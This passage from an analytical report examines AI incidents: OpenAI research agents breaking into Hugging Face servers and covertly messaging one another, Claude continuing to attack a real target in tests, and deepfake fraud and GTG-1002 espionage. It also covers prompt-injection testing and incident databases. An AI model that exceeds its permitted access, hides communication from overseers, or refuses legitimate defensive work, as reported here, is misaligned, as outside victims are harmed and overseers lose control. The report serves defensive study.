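OpenAI called what it reported to the 100 organisations "misaligned agent activity". Misaligned behaviour departs from what a model's developers intended. Hugging Face had called the July case a security incident from the start. Anthropic described its own cases as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, similarly attributed Anthropic's cases to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments.

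How a problem is labelled can affect who hears about it. Security teams have an established routine for reporting software flaws, and OpenAI followed it in early July when it told JFrog about the weakness in the server within a day or so of finding it. OpenAI had no comparable routine for agents that were secretly passing messages to one another. According to its report, the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at that time. Staff who had linked the network scanning to a hacking test in June may have found it less alarming because hacking is expected in such a test.

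OpenAI concludes that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its response plan, with rules for when staff must escalate a case and who decides whether to notify those affected. Legal duties to report such cases vary by jurisdiction.

There is a good argument for treating the July case as misalignment. After OpenAI fixed the flaw that agents had used in June, agents found another. A company that thinks only about security might keep repairing servers without asking why its training produced agents that attack them. The Decoder reported that METR has called for investigations that try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address it.

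Whatever the cause, a victim has to know which systems the agent entered, what it took and which passwords to replace. The phrase "misaligned agent activity" includes none of this information, and readers may take it to mean an odd chatbot response instead of a break-in. Anthropic described its cases as operational failures. That is convincing as an explanation of how Claude got online, but less so of why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. A single case can involve both operational failure and misalignment. It would be simpler for companies to decide whom to notify based on the effect on outsiders, and to determine the cause afterwards.

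Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of control and spread to other people's computers. He added that the incident would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. A reader replied that prosecutors had proved that Morris acted intentionally, whereas OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness.

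Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A lack of malice may weaken the case for a prosecution, but it doesn't settle who should pay for the clean-up or show that OpenAI took reasonable care, given the warnings it had received.

### What the companies stopped and changed

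OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym tests on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. By 23 July it had shut down work on the family of research models involved, apart from one version that it found and stopped six days later. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it. It also removed the shared package server from the research environment, required agents' code to run in stronger sandboxes and began limiting the outside addresses that research systems could reach.

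Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on the companies that run tests for it, and began talks with METR about an independent review. According to the OECD entry, the cases also led to a temporary halt in training and to organisational changes.

These measures make tests slower and more expensive. They can also make tests less realistic, because some tasks need software or information from the internet. Anthropic has asked for a wider discussion of when realism justifies the risk. If companies cut back on hacking tests, they would know less about what a model can do before customers, or criminals who direct agents at victims, start using it.

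A fast response matters as well as isolation. On 11 July, the agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server about eleven and a half hours before they first ran a command on one. OpenAI's new monitoring aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, which would have left plenty of time to intervene. For the most severe alerts, staff must also pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If OpenAI had applied that rule to the alert of 27 June, staff would have had to stop the test, because responders had already confirmed that the alarm was real.

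## People who used working AI systems for crime and harassment

Companies normally handle a reported software flaw by reproducing it and releasing a patch, but this works poorly for abuse. Engineers can easily reproduce a scammer's cloned voice, but voice cloning is the product, and a patch that removed it would also stop an actor from using a copy of her own voice to record an audiobook. The victim may never have used the product and often can't tell which product made the recording. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) takes its title from Google's policy on abuse reports, which directs them to a separate channel.

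### Misuse in 2023 and early 2024

In *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), Marchal, Xu and colleagues, who all worked for parts of Google, collected 191 cases of misuse that the media had reported between January 2023 and March 2024. They left out accidents and separated tactics that exploit a model's capabilities from tactics that attack the model itself. Nearly nine in ten cases involved exploiting capabilities. The most common tactic was impersonating a real person, usually with generated audio or video.

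| Goal | Share | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing public opinion | 26.5% | Fake recordings of politicians |
| Making money from a product or service | 20.5% | Mass-produced articles and books, and paid "undressing" of celebrities |
| Fraud | 18.1% | Adverts in which a celebrity seems to promote an investment |
| Research | 14.9% | Tests of models' weaknesses |
| Harassment | 6.4% | Fake nude images of classmates |

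Marchal and colleagues describe these figures as shares of cases, but their table counts tactics, and one case could involve several. Influencing opinion, for example, accounts for 66 of the 249 recorded tactics. All the sexual images in the harassment cases targeted women and girls.

The study's main finding was that most misuse required very little technical skill. Forgery, impersonation and invented online personas all predate generative AI, but it made them cheaper and more convincing. Researchers carried out almost all of the attacks on the models themselves. The study found only two cases outside research: a tool that artists used to spoil their pictures as training data, and a chatbot with its restrictions removed.

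The researchers acknowledge that news reports are a skewed sample. A fake recording of a politician attracts journalists, but a company that loses money to fraud may not disclose it, and a competent spy may never be noticed. So the study is good evidence that easy misuse was widespread, but weaker evidence that skilled misuse was rare.

Later data support the first point. Piao and colleagues linked AI companies to 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, up to December 2024, and found that most concerned harmful content rather than technical flaws. Later events weaken the second point. Criminals have since attacked deployed systems, including in the thefts involving Cline and Grok's wallet, and skilled hackers have used AI agents to break into organisations.

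### The video call at Arup

One of the frauds in the study happened at Arup, a British engineering company. In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong received a message, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call in which the fraudsters had faked the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee sent about $25 million in 15 transfers before checking with head office.

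The fraud worked because seeing familiar faces on video was enough to get Arup's money released. The fraudsters didn't have to break into the company's computers. Even if investigators had identified the software that made the video, its maker would probably have found no fault to repair.

Suppose a company requires staff to phone the person requesting a payment, using a number from its own directory, before sending more than $50,000 to a new account. A convincing fake video is then not enough, because the fraudster also has to answer that phone. The rule also works against forged letters, and nobody has to judge whether a face is real. But it delays genuine urgent payments, and it fails if senior managers expect staff to make exceptions for them.

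### Stolen access to Microsoft's image generator

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that people were using its customers' access keys to make images that its rules prohibit. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), thieves had taken the keys from several companies, and the scheme's users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. These are Microsoft's allegations, not a court's findings.

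Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and price; and users, who ordered the images. The complaint says the software let less skilled people use stolen keys without writing any code.

Microsoft's announcement says the group collected exposed keys from public sources, but its complaint says it is not known exactly how the group obtained all of them. Programmers sometimes accidentally publish keys in public code. Keeping keys out of code and replacing them regularly would have made this part of the scheme harder, regardless of any limits on what the image generator could produce.

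Microsoft sued in December 2024, and the court unsealed the case in January 2025, as The Record reported. A court order let the company seize a website the group depended on. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It withheld the names of two people in the United States to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases.

After the seizure, some members blamed one another and others posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft presents this reaction as evidence of a powerful deterrent. The reaction is good evidence that the lawsuit alarmed them, but Microsoft gives no figures for abuse before and after the seizure, and the members may have moved to another service.

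The stolen keys also made the legal case easier, because Microsoft could accuse the group of unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It accused even three users who apparently made no forbidden images. If a paying customer had made the same pictures with their own key, Microsoft could have closed the account, but after the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling it would have struggled to call this hacking. Microsoft seeks damages for its own losses, and the celebrities in the pictures are not parties to the case.

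### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025 and January 2026, X users made sexualised images with Grok without needing a stolen access key. They asked it to alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less, and Grok posted the results publicly, often directly below the women's own posts. Some of the images showed children.

xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. In mid-January it said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked the chatbot, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. On 26 January the European Commission opened its own investigation. It wanted to know whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before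 it added Grok's features.

xAI could have foreseen the abuse of Grok, because Marchal and colleagues had described paid "undressing" services two years earlier. Grok made such images quickly and for free, and posted them publicly, so a harasser didn't need to find an audience.

The case also shows that abuse sometimes leaves a company with something to patch. xAI couldn't change its users' intentions, but it could decide what Grok would do to a stranger's photograph. Charging for the feature was a weak remedy because it gave the company a payment record that might identify an abuser but did nothing for the woman in the picture. Refusing the edits protects her better, though it slightly inconveniences people who want to alter a photograph of themselves. Refusing them can't stop someone who uses another image model on their own computer.

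### GTG-1002 and the missing evidence

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had used Claude for espionage. It named the group GTG-1002 and believed the Chinese state sponsored it. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including technology, finance and chemical companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals first reported ‘AI-orchestrated cyber espionage’ campaign using Claude* (2025). Anthropic said only a few of the break-ins succeeded. It banned the accounts, notified the organisations affected and contacted the authorities.

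Anthropic claimed that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a cyber espionage campaign. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that security experts were sceptical. One asked why a model would give attackers what they wanted 90 per cent of the time when other people got flattery, refusals and nonsense. Critics also complained that Anthropic had not published indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file names that let other organisations check whether the same hackers have broken into their systems.

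Anthropic partly answered the first objection in its own report, where it acknowledged that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. The company first wrote that Claude made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The correction is large, but it doesn't affect the claim that the break-ins took place. Neither the admission nor the correction included the traces that outsiders had asked for.

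The percentage is also hard to interpret. Suppose an operation takes 1,000 commands and an agent issues 900 of them, while a person chooses the target, decides when to break in and selects what to steal. Measured by commands, the agent has done 90 per cent of the work, but the operation still depends on the person. Anthropic said people made the important decisions in the real operation. The figure is best read as a sign of how much labour the hackers saved.

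### The PaperCut break-ins

In September 2026 GreyNoise, a company that studies internet attacks through a network of sensors, provided better evidence of an attack by AI agents. PaperCut, which makes print management software, had published a security warning on 27 August. On 31 August an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, began using AI to develop an exploit for two flaws in the software. The first break-in at a real organisation came just under four hours later.

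By 2 September the attacker's agents had compromised at least 440 copies of PaperCut at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Schools and other educational organisations ran 204 of those copies, probably because so many of them use the software. GreyNoise worked with other companies to warn the victims.

The agents collected login credentials from 280 of the 440 systems, but they gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations, or about 3 per cent. At one American high school this took seven minutes. The attacker had not followed up every break-in when GreyNoise last looked, so the 3 per cent doesn't show how well the other organisations could have resisted. GreyNoise doesn't know whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access.

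Once the full campaign began, the agents entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds. An ordinary program can also attack many computers at once when someone has written a working exploit, so this speed is weak evidence of what AI contributed. The four hours of preparation are more informative, as is GreyNoise's observation that a bug in the attacker's tools was found and fixed automatically during the campaign. But GreyNoise doesn't compare the campaign with one by an equally skilled person without AI, so it is hard to say how much time the agents saved.

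The attacker remained involved. GreyNoise's timeline shows that the software prompted for permission to continue at one point. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes files from the attacker's own computers that record user interruptions, failures and repeated attempts. Both companies sell security services, but their separate investigations and published technical traces make this case easier to check than GTG-1002.

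The attacker told the agents to avoid 28 countries, but GreyNoise's table shows 20 compromised systems in eight of them, including nine in South Africa. Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026) also reports victims in Russia, though the table lists none there. GreyNoise calls this "Agents Gone Wild" but says the cause is uncertain. The agents may have ignored the instruction, or the database the attacker used to estimate a computer's country from its internet address may have contained errors.

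Ordinary precautions still helped. A web firewall stopped the attacker in at least one case, and PaperCut had released emergency patches before the campaign started. But the first break-in came four days after the warning, which is little time for a school with a small technical staff. Such schools may have even less time if agents speed up exploit development.

The agents ran on OpenAI's Codex but used a DeepSeek model instead of an OpenAI one. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes another hacker who used a DeepSeek model to search for targets and start attacks without human intervention. In that campaign, the hacker carried out the break-ins with confirmed effects manually.

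### How providers look for abuse

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it. Microsoft's complaint describes how the company monitors its OpenAI service. Classifiers check both the request and the model's answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade each as safe, low, medium or high. Other software looks for patterns, such as a customer whose requests are flagged often or for serious content. Authorised employees may then read the flagged material. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before Microsoft suspends the account. If the abuse is severe or repeated, Microsoft may suspend the account without giving the customer that chance.

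Services need people to review flagged material because abuse is rare, so false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are abusive. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the abuse and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everything else will produce 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, reviewing them all would take more than 40 people working eight-hour days.

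Looking at accounts instead of single requests reduces the load. Someone who sends 300 harmless requests a month would get a false flag about once every three months, and has less than a 1 in 250 chance of getting three in one month. An abuser would usually reach three flags within four or five requests. These figures assume that false flags fall at random, which they don't. A security researcher who studies malware, or a counsellor who writes about self-harm, may set off the classifier every day for good reasons.

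Stolen keys cause a different problem, because the activity appears under an honest customer's name. Suspending the account stops the abuse but also cuts off that customer. A sudden change in what a customer requests, or in where the requests come from, is a better clue than the content alone.

This kind of monitoring reduces users' privacy to some extent. Microsoft stored requests and answers for up to 30 days, although its reviewers could open only those the system had flagged. Customers with confidential data could apply to have the monitoring turned off, in which case Microsoft stored nothing. That protects a hospital's records, for example, but leaves Microsoft with much less evidence if somebody misuses the hospital's account.

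Refusals can also obstruct defenders. In July 2026, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hackers and defenders often need to know the same things about a flaw, and GTG-1002 got Claude's help by posing as security testers. Providers can offer verified researchers wider access, but then they have to collect proof of identity, and independent researchers may find it harder to qualify than employees of large companies.

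Providers' threat reports describe only some of the abuse they noticed on their own services. If the PaperCut attacker ran the DeepSeek model on private computers, no provider could have seen the requests or closed an account. Readers also can't tell from a report on ten banned groups how many others went unnoticed, or how many honest users the provider banned by mistake. The provider chooses which cases to publish and benefits if readers find its detection impressive.

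Some omissions are justified. Microsoft left the images and the requests that produced them out of its filings to keep them from spreading further, and it did not name the celebrities. Withholding technical traces is harder to justify, because potential victims can use them to search their own records. A provider that doesn't want to publish these traces can share them privately with defenders, or let outside investigators examine its evidence, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion.

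## How incidents are recorded and what the records can show

Researchers and policymakers who want to know how AI systems cause harm often start with public collections of incidents. The people who run these collections draw on companies' threat reports, news stories, court filings and security research. Before a case is included, someone has to notice the harm, realise that an AI system was involved and tell other people. A collector then has to find the account and decide that it fits the collection's rules.

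Many cases never reach an incident collection. Suppose 1,000 people lose money to callers with cloned voices, 300 of them realise that the voice was fake, and 100 of those go to the police. If journalists write about five of these cases and an editor of the collection finds three of the articles, the collection will contain 0.3 per cent of the 1,000 cases. An incident in which an AI agent deletes a well-known company's database is much more likely to be included, so the collection could contain more deletions than voice frauds even if voice fraud were far more common.

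Four collections come up often in work on AI security:

| Collection | How a case gets in | Latest size |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Contributors submit attacks on AI systems, and MITRE selects cases | 42 case studies in November 2025 |
| AI Incident Database | Readers and editors find published reports, and editors group those about the same event | Numbering above 1,800 in autumn 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Language models classify news stories | About 19,000 incidents and hazards in November 2026 |
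| Agent Incident Registry | Curators search 17 kinds of source and check a quotation for every record | 487 records in September 2026 |

The figure for ATLAS comes from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's changelog. It has probably grown, because MITRE has since moved to monthly releases (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). The AI Incident Database had reached at least Incident 1803, but incident numbers are labels and may not match the total.

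### Who acted in MITRE's first eleven cases

MITRE's collection began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table of the steps an attacker might take against a machine learning system. Microsoft contributed to it. MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS in June 2021, with 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). An early version of the *Case Studies Page* accepted only attacks that compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a commercial machine learning system in use. The Tempe crash involved no attack, so it could not have qualified.

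The page describes eleven cases:

| Who acted | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile actors | 3 | Tay, the ransomware variants on VirusTotal, the fake camera for face verification |
| Outside researchers | 5 | Clearview AI, GPT-2, Proofpoint, online translation services, Cylance |
| Authorised red teams | 3 | Two Microsoft systems, a commercial face-identification service |

Even the count of three hostile actors is generous, since nobody knows who uploaded the ransomware variants or why.

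The translation case is typical of how outside researchers worked. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, sent sentences to Google Translate, Bing Translator and Systran Translate and used the translations to train a model that imitated these services. They then looked for inputs that fooled the imitation model and tried them on the real services. Some of these inputs made Google's and Systran's websites change particular words, drop sentences or produce vulgar translations.

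The GPT-2 case is hard to call an attack, because nobody tampered with OpenAI's systems or even queried them. OpenAI was releasing this early language model in stages, and researchers built their own version of the largest model before OpenAI published it. They worked from public documentation, similar data and another public model. As a result, OpenAI lost control over the timing of the release.

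Microsoft's staff attacked the company's own systems in two exercises. In one, they used a valid account to find a model and its training data, searched offline for inputs that would fool the model, and then sent those inputs to the live service. In the other, they built a program that kept altering an image, too slightly for a person to notice, until the model misread it.

MITRE introduced the eleven cases as evidence that attacks "are being seen in-the-wild". Security companies and training sites have since used stronger language. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, for example, calls the case studies "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals". Almost every target was a working product or service, so the claim about real systems is largely justified. But a reader may take "real-world attacks" to mean that criminals carried them out, which is true of three cases at most. MITRE was more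 careful in a 2023 leaflet, which says that ATLAS also draws on "realistic demonstrations" by red teams and security groups.

Whether an attack came from a researcher or a criminal matters less to an engineer who wants to know whether a technique works. The Cylance bypass was just as dangerous to customers whoever discovered it. The difference matters much more to a manager deciding whether to spend money on preventing computed attacks or on replacing stolen passwords, because the eleven cases are poor evidence of what criminals usually do. MITRE also chose the cases to cover a range of attacks, attackers and products, so three out of eleven is not an estimate of how many attacks come from hostile people.

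The fake-camera fraud is the clearest crime among the eleven, but it is also one of the hardest to check. MITRE names the person who reported it but lists no public source. The same is true of all three red-team exercises. MITRE's 2023 leaflet mentions a case study in which an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition caused losses of more than $77 million. This appears to be the same fraud, but the leaflet gives no source for the figure.

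ATLAS had grown to 33 case studies by September 2025. The newer ones may not divide in the same way as the first eleven, especially since companies now help to supply them. According to Cunningham and Dotter, a project with 16 companies, including several banks and security vendors, produced more than 20 new case studies. MITRE has also begun to grade its techniques by the evidence behind them. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means that someone has shown a technique to work in research or an academic setting. This helps readers avoid mistaking a laboratory result for a common crime, but the grade applies to the technique, so they still have to read each case to find out who acted.

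### Counting news reports

The AI Incident Database covers a much wider range of harm, including accidents and deepfakes. Its editors can group many reports under one incident number. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, is Incident 1604 and had 12 reports by the autumn. An entry records what somebody has reported, not what a court or investigator has established, and most titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

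The database gained 148 incidents between May and July 2026, according to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*. Atherton had counted 108 in the three months to January. This 37 per cent increase does not measure a change in harm, because editors can add cases years after the events. The summer batch included a wrongful arrest from 2021 and an earthquake-warning failure from 2023.

The batch also included a large group of cases from Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of fabricated videos around an election there, so he searched local coverage for earlier cases that the foreign press had missed. Of the batch's 25 cases of political influence, 14 concern Kosovo. Political influence makes up 17 per cent of the whole batch, but about 8 per cent if we leave out the 15 cases whose titles clearly concern Kosovo, one of which was a health scam.

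The search was still worth doing because it preserved evidence that an English-speaking researcher would probably never have found, and because it suggests that other countries may have many unrecorded cases. But the results reflect where Atherton looked more than how Kosovo compares with its neighbours, and he warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency.

These choices also affect any project that uses the database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to sort the same reports by type of harm and other features. MIT tested eight models against expert reviewers, which can show whether the sorting is accurate, but even perfect sorting would leave out incidents that nobody submitted.

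The OECD relies on automation from the first step. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a supplier processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of the events concern AI. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one decides whether each of the rest is an incident, a hazard or neither. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event receives the majority label. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to produce a second entry for it.

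The OECD defines a hazard as something that could plausibly lead to an incident. This is broader than a near miss, because nothing has to have gone wrong. In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed as hazards a Federal Reserve survey about financial risks, United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and a robotics start-up that had failed to pay its staff after its chief executive borrowed company money to buy a house. Each of these entries counts the same as a death would towards the monitor's total of about 19,000.

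Some entries labelled as incidents are also doubtful. In Greece, swindlers used a cloned voice to imitate an elderly couple's daughter, but the mother became suspicious and stopped the theft. The monitor's model still labelled this an incident because the swindlers had attempted harm. In another entry, Microsoft denied that AI had caused a 12-hour outage, but the model labelled it an AI incident because the company's AI assistant was among the services that stopped working.

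The monitor is therefore useful for finding recent events in many countries, but its total is not a count of people harmed by AI. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents and that the articles are not verified. The title of the OECD's own study of the data, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, accurately describes what the monitor tracks.

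### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues used a slower method for incidents involving agents. They searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability notices, court records, the press and existing databases, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. They required each record to have a source they had retrieved and an exact quotation supporting the event. They set aside another 52 leads that lacked such support.

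One curator made or settled the original labels, and a second person checked them all. The second person could see the curator's labels, so the check could catch mistakes but couldn't show whether two people working separately would agree. The quotation rule confirms that a source made a claim, but the claim may still be false.

The registry separates how an event became public from whether it hurt anyone:

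| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or misuse observed in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

In a responsible disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the company so it can fix the flaw, ideally before anyone is hurt.

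A few of the labels are debatable. One of the three research demonstrations with realized harm appears to be Bar Lanyado's harmless package, which he registered under a name that language models had invented. Kumar and colleagues count it as realized harm because it was downloaded more than 30,000 times and used in companies' code. The companies had unintentionally run a stranger's package, but it did them no damage. In one of the two harmful disclosures, someone used a stolen release token to publish an unauthorised version of a package. This sounds like the attack on Cline, which could equally be classed as an attack in actual use.

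Counting records can also mislead, because a campaign gets one record regardless of how many victims it has. Under that rule, the PaperCut attacker's break-ins at 395 organisations would count as one record, and so would OpenClaw's deletion of emails from Summer Yue's inbox.

Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents and so has an interest in making agents look dangerous. They had planned a correction process independent of the company, but it was not running when they froze the data on 5 September 2026. However, they warn repeatedly against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail. The project's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, is less consistent. It warns that "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked", but also says that users could run a simple query to check whether one type of attack accounts for most incidents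 in actual use, although a query can show this only for incidents in the registry.

### A test suite with an attacker in every case

The registry is more useful for checking what safety tests leave out. InjecAgent, for example, leaves out accidents. Its 1,054 cases pair each of 17 tools that a user might ask an agent to use with each of 62 attacks, and in every case the tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction.

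Kumar and colleagues divide the places where agents operate into 12 kinds. They match InjecAgent's cases to only three of these: 434 resemble the work of an office assistant, 434 that of a browser agent and 186 that of a coding agent. The matching is a judgement, because InjecAgent runs its cases in a generic test program.

The suite's lack of accidents is a firmer finding. To test for a failure like the one at Replit, an evaluator could give an agent a harmless task, make its database queries come back empty during a code freeze, and check whether it changes anything. The evaluator could also simulate a mistake that gives the agent too much access, or interrupt the agent halfway through a job and see how it recovers.

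InjecAgent was designed to test prompt injection, so leaving out accidents is hardly a flaw, but a company might mistake a good score for general evidence of safety. A single well-documented record in the registry may be enough to show such a company that it has overlooked a kind of failure, though the registry can't show how much of the testing budget that failure deserves.

### How publication changes the percentages

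Across the whole registry, 184 of 487 records (38 per cent) involve realized harm. If researchers had published 100 responsible disclosures instead of 199, and one of the 100 had involved realized harm, the registry would have 388 records, 183 of them (47 per cent) with realized harm. The share would be nine percentage points higher because researchers had published less, with no change in how agents behaved.

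If researchers had published twice as many disclosures, with four cases of realized harm among them, the share involving realized harm would have fallen to 27 per cent. A company that started paying people to find flaws in its agents could therefore make agents look safer by this measure before it had fixed any flaws.

The blog Embrace the Red has a similar effect on the real data. It supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted. Of all 336 records, 24 per cent involve realized harm. The share rises to 31 per cent without that blog and to 40 per cent without the ten largest sources. None of these is the correct figure for agents in general, because removing a source doesn't make the remaining ones representative.

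The same problem can create a false pattern. In those 336 records, realized harm occurred in 8 per cent of cases involving assistants and 54 per cent of cases involving fully autonomous systems, which act without a person approving each step. This almost sevenfold difference may reflect the mix of records rather than the effect of autonomy. Disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm, make up 76 of the 83 records about assistants but only 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous systems.

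Most of the difference disappears if we count only accidents and attacks in actual use. Harm occurred in 6 of 7 such records (86 per cent) for assistants and 30 of 33 (91 per cent) for fully autonomous systems, though seven records are too few for a precise comparison. It is reasonable to worry that autonomous systems still cause far more accidents per task, but we can't check this from the registry because nobody knows how many tasks either kind of system performed.

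### What practitioners reported

Surveys can reach cases that never became public. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. The lead researcher, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft, had also led the 2019 catalogue of failures, and his team asked each organisation which of the catalogue's eleven kinds of attack would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing and two chose adversarial examples. The published answers add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, although each could choose only one attack.

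The researchers thought poisoning had caught companies' attention "perhaps because of the cultural significance of Tay". One financial company, which used machine learning to recommend products to customers, did mention Tay and worried about inappropriate recommendations. The paper gives no similar statement from the others, so Tay's influence is a plausible guess supported by one company's statement. If the guess is right, companies' greatest fear came partly from a case in which the poisoning itself is poorly documented.

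The interviews are good evidence of what worried these organisations, but not of what had happened to them. Only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, so many were ranking dangers they knew little about. One security analyst worried more about targeted phishing and malware and said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Most of the organisations worked in fields such as security, health and government, and none were start-ups. The researchers asked only about attacks, so the answers can't show whether the organisations feared accidents more.

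Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four, or 17.3 per cent, said yes. When the researchers asked for descriptions, the number of recognisable attacks on machine learning was much smaller:

| What the 24 described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
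| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other ordinary security problems | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Five of 139 is 3.6 per cent, and even that may be too high. Two of the three evasion cases involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the practitioners doubted that anyone had caused the errors deliberately. In one of the poisoning cases, a partner company's employees who labelled training data feared that automation would replace them, and they delayed or sabotaged the work. Such a case would be unlikely to appear in an incident database, because neither company would have much reason to publicise it.

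Another participant described an accident that looked like poisoning. Because of a badly configured filter, one family of malware had become so common in the training data that the new model was worse than the previous one. In the VirusTotal case, MITRE inferred poisoning from a flood of similar files, but the same damage can happen by accident.

The 17.3 per cent figure covers only the study's participants, not the whole industry. Grosse and colleagues recruited them through personal contacts and online groups, including one for a toolkit used to defend models against attacks. The figure could be too high, because people interested in attacks were probably more likely to answer, and some of those who declined said they had no experience of the subject. It could also be too low, because practitioners, like the researchers in the phishing-detector study, can't report attacks they failed to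 notice, and one person refused to take part, citing confidentiality.

### Missing denominators

Calculating an accident rate requires a denominator, the number of times something could have gone wrong. Suppose one agent has 20 known accidents in 10 million tasks and another has five in 100,000. The first has had 2 accidents per million tasks and the second 50. Comparing only the number of accidents would make the second agent look safer, although its accident rate is 25 times as high. This comparison of rates assumes that the tasks are equally difficult and that people report both agents' accidents equally well.

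In an email quoted in Basu's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, said customers trust aviation far more than AI because the government records accidents and knows how safe flying is per mile. That rate depends on the miles flown as well as the number of accidents. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA, which also collects voluntary reports of aviation safety problems, warns that these reports cannot be used to estimate how often the problems occur. Mandatory reporting of AI incidents would make the count more complete, but regulators would still need to know how much people use each system to calculate a rate.

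Companies that run AI systems could use their own records to count both incidents and total uses. Anthropic came close when it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations, or about 4 in 100,000. That rate is accurate for those tests if the review caught every case. It can't be applied to customers' use, because in the tests Claude was trying to hack something and had an internet connection it was not supposed to have. The rate would be a useful baseline for Anthropic's next review of similar tests.

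## What changed in security practice

A company can learn from a single case without knowing how common such cases are. Showing that a particular case led to a particular rule is harder, because people who write rules seldom explain where each one came from. The best public evidence is what they cite, which may be an incident, a piece of research, or something else.

### Microsoft's questions and severity ratings

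Microsoft builds its software under a company-wide process called the Security Development Lifecycle. Siva Kumar and colleagues reported in 2019 that the company had changed this process to take account of their catalogue of failures. It put the change into practice through a set of questions for design reviews and a bug bar, which is a table that helps staff decide how serious each kind of flaw is.

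*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) lists the questions to help security engineers and data scientists work together despite their different training. A team has to say whether it trains on data from users, how it would notice tampering, and whether it could go back to an earlier version of the model. It also has to say whether the model returns raw confidence scores, like those that let researchers copy Proofpoint's email filter.

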